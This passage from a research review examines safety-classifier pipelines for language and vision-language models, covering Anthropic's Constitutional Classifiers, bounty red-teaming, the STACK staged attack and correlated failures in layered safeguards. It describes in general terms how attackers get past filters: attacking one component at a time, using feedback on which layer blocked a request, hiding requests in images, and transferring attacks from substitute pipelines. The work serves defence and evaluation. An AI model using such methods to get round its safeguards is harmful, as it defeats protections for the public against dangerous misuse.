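With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier stops the answer at the third token, and the lower fourth score makes no difference. One mistakenly high score can therefore block a harmless answer. The researchers began training with *p<sub>t</sub>*, which gives a learning signal at every token, and gradually moved to *m<sub>t</sub>*, which matches how the system works in use. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped the answer too late in 117 cases, after the visible part was already harmful.

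### What the red-teamers achieved

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports contained jailbreaks that met this standard on more than six questions. No reported jailbreak got fully detailed answers to more than five.

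That prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a longer list of allowed content, and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

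These figures come from different systems, so it would be wrong to combine them. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming had the 44% refusal rate, while the version with the 0.38-point increase had faced only prepared attacks. That increase also applies only to chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

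A public demonstration in February 2025 came closer to testing a practical system. It covered eight questions on chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them once somebody found a weakness.

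How much protection remains when some answers get through? Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a person with full answers completes each step 95% of the time, and one with half the detail 50% of the time. Their best red-teamer got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a partial one. The chance of completing a step is then

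0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and the chance of completing all 50 is 0.77<sup>50</sup>, or about two in a million. Without classifiers it is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 7.7%.

The difference is this large only if the attacker has one try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance of completing each step rises to 1 − 0.23³ = 0.988, and the chance of finishing to about 54%, compared with 99% without classifiers. The researchers call the model illustrative and accept that people could recover from some errors by asking again. The truth probably lies between the one-try and three-try results, since a failed step can be slow to notice and expensive to repeat.

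### The successor reads both sides of the conversation

Further testing found that some attacks hid the request from the input classifier, while others produced answers that looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the request. These disguises often made the model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This gap was worrying because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that impaired the model less.

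The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes the answer. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one sends suspicious exchanges to the larger one instead of refusing them, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

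The final system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. When the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a blocking threshold of 0, the exchange would go through despite the probe's positive score.

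Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with paid red-teamers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-teaming attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
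| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system clearly needs less extra computing than the first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure at about 1%, down from 23.7%. The refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at most one harmless request in 2,000 would have been refused. Anthropic claims an 87% drop, but this compares the rate with the 0.38-point increase reported in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt earlier design in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates.

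The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. If the final system were no stronger than the earlier design, and every attempt had the same small chance of finding a high-risk jailbreak, the final system's share of the 14 found would be this low about one time in seven. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions during the testing. The most serious attacks are better evidence. Four jailbreaks got all eight questions answered on the earlier design, and none did so on the final system in 1,736 hours. But the bounty programme had found no such jailbreak for the third system either, and experts outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

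Anthropic still relies on the distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks. In June 2026 it still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, then its most capable model. It described the jailbreak that had led the US government to intervene as potentially "narrow, non-universal" (Willison, 2026).

None of these studies shows how well the classifiers handle images. Some participants in the first programme tried putting text in pictures, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate result for this, and Cunningham and colleagues report no image tests. An attack that puts part of the request in a picture would test whether Anthropic's current classifiers, which check uploaded files, combine image and text as well as the model does.

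### An open pipeline defeated in stages

Outsiders can't examine the components of Anthropic's pipeline, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Oxford, built their own in *STACK*. They put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight text model. They compared several published safety classifiers with Gemma 2, a general model given only instructions and a few examples. Gemma 2 did best, even against ShieldGemma, which Google had made from the same model.

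McKenzie and colleagues used ClearHarm, a set of requests to which any useful answer could contribute to serious harm. They first tried three ordinary jailbreak methods not designed to get past classifiers, and all three failed on every request against the Gemma 2 pipeline. They then built an attack with a separate part for each component, similar to the multi-faceted attack on VLMs, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests.

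Two of the test conditions favoured the defence. The researchers set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, which they call impractically high. If the classifiers had been set to refuse fewer harmless requests, they would also have caught fewer attacks. In addition, only an answer with the highest harmfulness score counted as a success for the attacker. Other conditions favoured the attacker, who could see which stage had blocked each request and so work on one component at a time. An attack also counted as successful if any of 40 rewordings of the request worked, and the 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack.

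In a second test, the researchers developed the attack on a substitute pipeline with different classifiers, then used it on the original, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests. They present this as an attack without access to the target, but to save time they tried versions of the attack on the target's separate components and chose the most promising. An attacker without that access would have to test versions on the whole pipeline, which the researchers consider possible but did not do.

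The pipeline still gave some protection, because even the 71% success rate was below that of the best ordinary attack on Qwen3-14B without classifiers. A streaming output classifier, which reads the answer as it appears, might have given more. McKenzie and colleagues tested only classifiers that read the finished answer, and they say their transferred attack would not work against a streaming one. They also report vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 that they found by attacking one component at a time, so this approach is not limited to small open models.

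### A model that checks its own answers

Many people who run open-weight models cannot train a classifier. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) tested a defence for them that uses only instructions. It combines Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues also tested, with a reminder to refuse harmful requests. The same model then rereads its answer without the conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it judges the answer harmful.

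The researchers first ran 300 harmful requests once each, then gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts at each. They measured false alarms on a separate set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table also lists spotlighting and the reminder separately.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: fixed | Qwen2.5-7B: ten tries | Qwen2.5-7B: false alarms | Llama 3.1-8B: fixed | Llama 3.1-8B: ten tries | Llama 3.1-8B: false alarms |
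|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate in every test, though on Llama its lead over the reminder alone could be due to chance. It depends heavily on how well the model recognises harm in its own answers, which the researchers suggest is one reason it held up much better on Llama than on Qwen. It more than doubled the false alarms on both models.

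Most of the added protection came from the output check. On Qwen, attacks in the fixed test succeeded 18.3% of the time with the two input measures together, hardly better than with Spotlighting alone, and adding the output check reduced this to 9.7%. The output check also caused only 16 of the 49 false alarms on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Using the output check alone might therefore offer a better balance between protection and false alarms, but the researchers did not test this.

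The rise in attack success from one attempt to ten may be somewhat exaggerated. An automated judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and the search stopped at the first one it marked as a success. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false success about 9.6% of the time. The study argues that its comparisons are fair because it used the same judge throughout. This is true of comparisons between defences, but not of those between one attempt and ten, because more attempts give the judge more chances to err. False successes could account for much of the increase for the layered defence on Llama, but not for the 35-point increase on Qwen.

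### Lessons for the design of a pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues advise providers not to reveal which layer blocked a request. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running each request through every stage even after one has flagged it, because a quick refusal reveals that an early stage was responsible. The staged attack succeeded 71% of the time with this information and 33% without it. But the attack that had the information was also developed on the target itself and used 507 hours of computing on high-end chips, compared with 15 for the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from knowing which layer blocked a request.

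Two other results suggest that secrecy has limited value. In the November 2026 study, hiding the model's replies from the attacker reduced successful attacks on the layered defence from 48 to 41 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, using only information about whether the system had blocked each request. Concealing which layer blocked a request still has little downside for a consumer chatbot, and it probably slows attacks. The case is weaker for developers, who need to know why a request failed. Sending everything through every stage would also cancel the saving in Anthropic's final system, where only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger classifier.

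The attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries. To catch attacks like this, UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that checks each request separately can't detect a long search. Its researchers spent months developing the method and used accounts exempt from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. Monitoring across requests is less useful against an attacker who practises on another model first. The transferred version of the staged attack needed only 40 queries to the target for each harmful request.

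To make it harder for attackers to practise on other systems, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping classifiers private, not releasing close relatives of them, and training them on data that nobody else has. Their transfer result supports this only in part, since a third of the attacks transferred between classifiers built on models from two different companies. In the November 2026 study, only 7% of the attacks that had beaten the defended Qwen also beat Llama with the same defence, with one try per attack. Using different components therefore seems to reduce transfer, but the amount varies greatly with the attack.

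Whether the output classifier should read the request is a harder choice. Cunningham and colleagues found about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt when it did, but this is weak evidence because there were only two such jailbreaks. McKenzie and colleagues kept the request away from their output classifier so that text written to mislead the input classifier could not also mislead the output classifier. The November 2026 defence does the same. Both arguments are sound, and a provider that can afford it could use an exchange classifier and a separate output classifier, a combination that Cunningham and colleagues mention but did not test. The case for including the request is stronger for VLMs, because their answers often depend on the picture.

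The first stage of a cascade has to let almost nothing harmful through, because later stages never receive what it clears. The November 2026 researchers learned this from an earlier design in which a classifier decided which requests needed protection. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that design. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, although this sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

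Providers also need to test the software around the classifiers. In Anthropic's programme, a programming error released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, which made one early report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

### Why one pipeline held and the other did not

The quality of the classifiers partly explains the different results. Anthropic trained large models on extensive data for this single purpose, and found that detection improved with classifier size and the amount of data. McKenzie and colleagues gave a nine-billion-parameter model a few examples, and the November 2026 defence used the guarded model itself as its classifier. These choices are realistic on a small budget, but the results are a poor guide to how well a leading company's filters can work.

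Anthropic's classifiers also had much less to recognise. They covered only biological weapons when first deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A narrow subject lets developers write precise rules and describe the harmless neighbouring topics in detail, but it leaves other subjects unprotected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing of leading models, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Most of the requests in the multi-faceted attack on VLMs, such as those about hate speech and illegal services, would fall outside the subject Anthropic's classifiers covered.

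The narrow scope does not fully explain the different results, since ClearHarm also consists of severe requests. The attackers also used different methods. Most of Anthropic's red-teamers worked by hand for a limited time, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that such testing could greatly overestimate security against a skilled attacker. McKenzie and colleagues used an automated search, and UK AISI later broke Constitutional Classifiers with another automated search.

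Both groups of attackers had a lot of feedback, so feedback explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Anthropic told its red-teamers how the system was built and, after their first submission, which answers had met the standard. McKenzie's attacker had information about which stage had blocked each request, and could use it thousands of times without fatigue.

The definition of success may matter as much as any of this. Anthropic's first programme asked for one jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, and no attacker found one. But red-teamers did get past the system on each question individually, with at least four successful reports for the hardest and more than 30 for the easiest. McKenzie and colleagues counted each request separately and allowed 40 rewordings. The prototype's record would look much worse if scored that way, and the 71% would probably be lower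 if a single wording had to work for every request.

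## Do layered safeguards fail independently?

Providers put several safeguards around a model so that one can stop what another misses. The usual argument is that if two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one of ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if the techniques always fail together.

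### Two layers with correlated failures

Real layers usually fall between these extremes. For two layers that receive the same input, the chance that both miss an attack is

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. The usual argument keeps only the first term.

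Suppose each layer misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The pair then misses

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055,

or 5.5% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past one layer. An independent second layer would stop 90 of those, but this one stops 45. That is a real gain over a single layer, but the pair still misses five and a half times as many attacks as the simple argument predicts.

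A low correlation can also mislead. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the correlation between their misses cannot exceed 0.30, even when the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses and so adds nothing.

Correlation between layers' errors lowers their combined false-alarm rate. If two layers each block 10% of harmless requests and either can block a request alone, together they block 19% when their errors are independent, but 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5, because they more often block the same requests.

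### Why separately built parts fail together

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also cites a recent version of the test by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. The models' programs also tended to fail together, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

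Eckhardt and Lee showed that a shared mistake isn't even necessary, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that a tenth of attacks are hard, and each layer misses 73% of those but only 3% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, together they miss

0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03² ≈ 0.054.

This 5.4% is almost the same as the 5.5% that a correlation of 0.5 produces, yet the layers have no flaw in common. A provider therefore can't conclude from correlated failures that the layers work too similarly. Replacing one layer with a different design may not help if the same attacks are hard for both layers to stop.

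Littlewood and Strigini discussed a further difficulty in 2004. In security, unlike in the safety of a bridge or a reactor, an attacker can look for the weakness that the safeguards share.

### Measurements without an adaptive attacker

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a University of Lancashire study, measured how often checks on an AI agent's actions failed together. The checks were a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked.

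| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges had a correlation of about 0.43, which happens to be close to the illustrative example. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear improvement. The rules and the judge, which work in entirely different ways, came close to what independence would predict, although Yang stresses that the data do not establish it.

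Combining different mechanisms is not enough if one of them is weak. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection of cloud and infrastructure tasks that they did not target. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the larger rule set caught no more of the actions that all three judges had missed than the original set did. On a collection from another research team, the failures of rules and judges, compared in pairs, were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

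*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests output filters against text jailbreaks, both alone and combined. Llama Guard and WildGuard reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% when used alone, leaving 33.0% and 29.2% of it. If the two filters failed independently, about 9.6% would remain with both, but the measured figure was 16.3%. With two more filters, 12.4% remained, compared with a predicted 2.7%. This comparison is rough because each figure averages the results of five attacks on two models, but it suggests that the third and fourth filters mostly caught what the others had already caught.

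Neither study included an attacker who adapted to the layers. Yang notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and *CASCADE* chose its attacks for their success on undefended models.

### Seven safeguards and attackers who knew them

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards for text models against attackers who knew each one. Two of the safeguards were probes that read the model's activations. They used 100 harmful requests and two old open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B, and ran two automated attacks three times each. The second, in which a language model reworded the request, used about a thirtieth as many trial prompts as the first.

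The table gives results for Vicuna, the main target. False refusals are the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | Success, first attack | Success, second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for text the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual-looking text | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
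| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the request | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard, a separate classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard looks like the only safeguard worth having against the first attack, which succeeded 3% of the time with the guard in place. The second attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed emphasise this increase, which can't be due to extra effort because the second attack made far fewer attempts. The guard also prevented very little of the second attack, which succeeded only 22% of the time on the unprotected model. The system prompt was the best safeguard against the second attack, although it had been useless against the first.

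A provider that used only one of the attacks to choose which layer to keep would therefore have chosen the less effective layer against the other attack. The two results also suggest that the guard and the system prompt could complement each other, but the researchers report results for combined safeguards only under the first attack.

They separate three easily confused questions: whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each layer using a different prompt for each, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, and what gets past the whole stack when the attacker targets all of it. The formula above applies only to two layers that receive the same prompt, but a provider mostly needs the answer to the third question.

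### Are the same requests reachable past each layer?

To test whether layers fail independently, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each one separately and compared the lists of requests that succeeded. The attack is partly random, so they first measured how similar the lists from repeated runs on the undefended model were. The average correlation was 0.62.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates that differed by up to 0.094. Five pairs exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, so no pair was distinguishable from two runs on the model with no safeguards.

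Most of the association came from differences in how difficult the requests were. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a statistical model of request difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the association. Eckhardt and Lee had described this effect.

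With a correlation of 0.6, the layers clearly do not fail independently, but this result is limited evidence about safeguards in general. Five of the six layers in these pairs hardly affected the attack, so comparing two of them was much like comparing two undefended runs and could reveal little about flaws they might share. The six pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but the guard failed so rarely under this attack that there was little to compare.

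Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only when safeguards sometimes fail. On Llama 2, the first attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 requests, and the correlation between undefended runs varied too much to serve as a baseline, from 0.17 to 0.50. Request difficulty explained only 34% of the association there, so the 71% figure does not hold generally.

### Do layers fail on the same input?

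The researchers next gave every layer the same 800 prompts, which came from attacks on each of the seven safeguards and on the undefended model. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none of them. Their failures therefore had a correlation of 1.0 with each other and with those of the undefended model, so the correlation between them does not show a shared weakness. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the prompts, while the guard blocked 786.

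Such a test needs results for the undefended model on the same prompts. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether two layers share a flaw or both do nothing.

The middle-layer probe shows that a safeguard can do well in an ordinary test and still block nothing under attack. Its AUROC was 0.93, meaning it scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts prepared against it. The attack lowered the scores so far that even the highest was well below the blocking threshold.

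The number of blocked prompts can also be misleading. On Llama 2, the same kind of probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but the outcome was almost the same as with no probe because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### What gets past the assembled stack?

Attacks on the full stack of seven safeguards succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% against the guard alone. That difference is far too small to measure reliably in 300 attempts, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without the guard.

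| Estimate for the six safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | about 14% |
| Counting requests that succeeded against every layer separately | 47.3% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57.3% |
| Strongest single layer | 64.7% |

The multiplication argument fails badly here. Six layers gave only 7.4 percentage points more protection than the best single layer. None of the four pairs that the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

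Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers. Chance in the attack could explain much of it instead. A request enters the 47% only if six separate searches all succeed on it, and any one of them may fail by bad luck. The same thing happens without safeguards. Two runs that each succeed 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62 should both succeed on only

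0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of requests. That is seven points below either run, about the same as the gaps of seven to nine points that the researchers found for pairs of layers. Combining separate tests still gives a provider too optimistic an estimate, but this experiment does not show that interactions are the reason.

Interactions between safeguards are much clearer in the false refusals. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards running alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. This test involved no attack search, so luck in the search can't explain the difference. The likely cause is that the system prompt and the majority vote both change what the model writes, and together they produce refusals that neither produces alone.

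The researchers calculate that independent layers would have refused 81% of requests. But they count the model's own refusals (8% of requests) once for every layer. Counting them once gives about 68%, so the layers' separate refusals overlapped less than the reported comparison suggests.

The full stack raised false refusals to 83%, from 26% with the guard alone, with no measurable gain against the first attack. On a second, harder set of 400 harmless requests, it answered only two. This stack refuses too many harmless requests to be deployed. A provider could choose better layers and thresholds, but would still have to measure the rates of false refusals and successful attacks on the assembled system.

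### What carries over to vision-language models

None of these experiments used images, and Vicuna and Llama 2 are far weaker than current models. The correlations and success rates are therefore weak evidence about a commercial VLM's stack. The reasons for caution are more likely to apply, since some requests are easier to get answered whatever the input, and a layer's strength depends on the attack. The staged attack on a text pipeline had already shown that an attacker can work on one component at a time.

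Images can make several layers fail together, regardless of difficulty or design, because those layers may not receive the image at all. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety classifiers around two open VLMs. The four classifiers that read only text blocked none of the requests contained entirely in an image. When a VLM first transcribed the image for them, they blocked between 67% and 90%.

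Stacking text-only filters can't stop attacks carried in images. Suppose half of all attacks are in text and half in images, and each of two filters misses 10% of the text attacks and all of the image attacks. Each filter misses 55% of attacks overall. Together they miss 50.5%, rather than the 30% found by multiplying their overall miss rates, even if they are fully independent on text. Language can create the same kind of blind spot. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of Telugu written in another script, which input and output classifiers may both be unable to read.

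Giving a filter the missing input can also make it block more harmless requests, and the size of the increase depends on the filter. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, transcription raised Llama Guard 3's blocking of image attacks by 70 percentage points and its blocking of harmless requests by 9. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points.

Their results also show why an average over attacks can make a stack look safer than it is. With the best single classifier, the average attack succeeded 17% of the time on one VLM and 20% on the other. But an attacker who could choose the best of eleven attacks for each request succeeded on 66% and 82% of requests, respectively. Combining defences of different kinds reduced this best-of-eleven success rate more than anything else the researchers tried. But they tested the combination with only one classifier and one VLM, and it refused far too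 many harmless requests to be practical.

A shared vision encoder is another possible cause of joint failure. If two image filters use the same encoder, one altered picture may cause errors in both. The effect is less clear when a filter shares its encoder with the VLM it protects. If both misclassify a photograph of a weapon as a toy, the filter lets it through, but the VLM may also be unable to give harmful help with it. A picture that the filter misclassifies but the VLM interprets correctly is more dangerous, and a shared encoder could make that mismatch less likely.

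### An experiment on a stack with images

Nobody appears to have measured all three kinds of failure for a stack around a VLM. The test of the multi-faceted attack varied the attack's parts but did not show which layers failed together on the same input. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides an open toolbox of 13 attacks and 15 defences for VLMs, which is a practical starting point. It evaluates the defences one at a time, so researchers would have to add tests of combined defences.

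A useful stack would contain a text-only input filter, two image-reading filters, the VLM's system prompt and safety training, and an output filter. The researchers should build one version in which the image-reading filters use the same encoder and another in which they use different ones. The filters should otherwise be as similar as possible, including in their miss rates, so that any difference in how often they fail together is likely to come from the encoder. The researchers should also run the output filter with and without the picture.

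Before building all this, the researchers should check that the undefended VLM sometimes gives harmful answers under attack and usually answers harmless requests. The results for Llama 2 show that the correlations can't be measured unless both are true.

The harmful requests should include some in text, some in images and some split between the two. At least two different adaptive attacks should target each layer separately and then the full stack. Running attacks several times on the undefended VLM would give the baseline correlation. Two runs are too few. On Llama 2, the first two runs gave a correlation of 0.50, and adding a third reduced the average to 0.30.

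Every attack input should then go to the undefended VLM and to every layer, even if another layer has already blocked it. This would measure the joint miss rates directly. As the transfer studies showed, each altered image also needs an unaltered version for comparison, and people should grade the answers.

The test must be large enough to find joint failures, which are rare when the layers are good. With 400 attacks and two layers that each miss 10%, about four attacks should get past both layers if their misses are independent, and 22 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. The multi-faceted results seem to be based on only 40 requests. In a test of that size, the correlated layers would have no joint misses about one time in ten.

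The harmless requests in a test need to be as varied as the attacks. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested multimodal classifiers on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of them. Some classifiers still flagged requests after the researchers replaced all the harmful content with meaningless material. A stack of such classifiers could score well against attacks just by reacting to the style of a request.

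If the two filters that share an encoder miss many more of the same altered images than the two with different encoders, after adjusting for how hard each image is, the shared encoder is a weakness of the stack. If both pairs do equally well, a provider would gain more from making sure every filter receives the whole request than from buying filters with different encoders.
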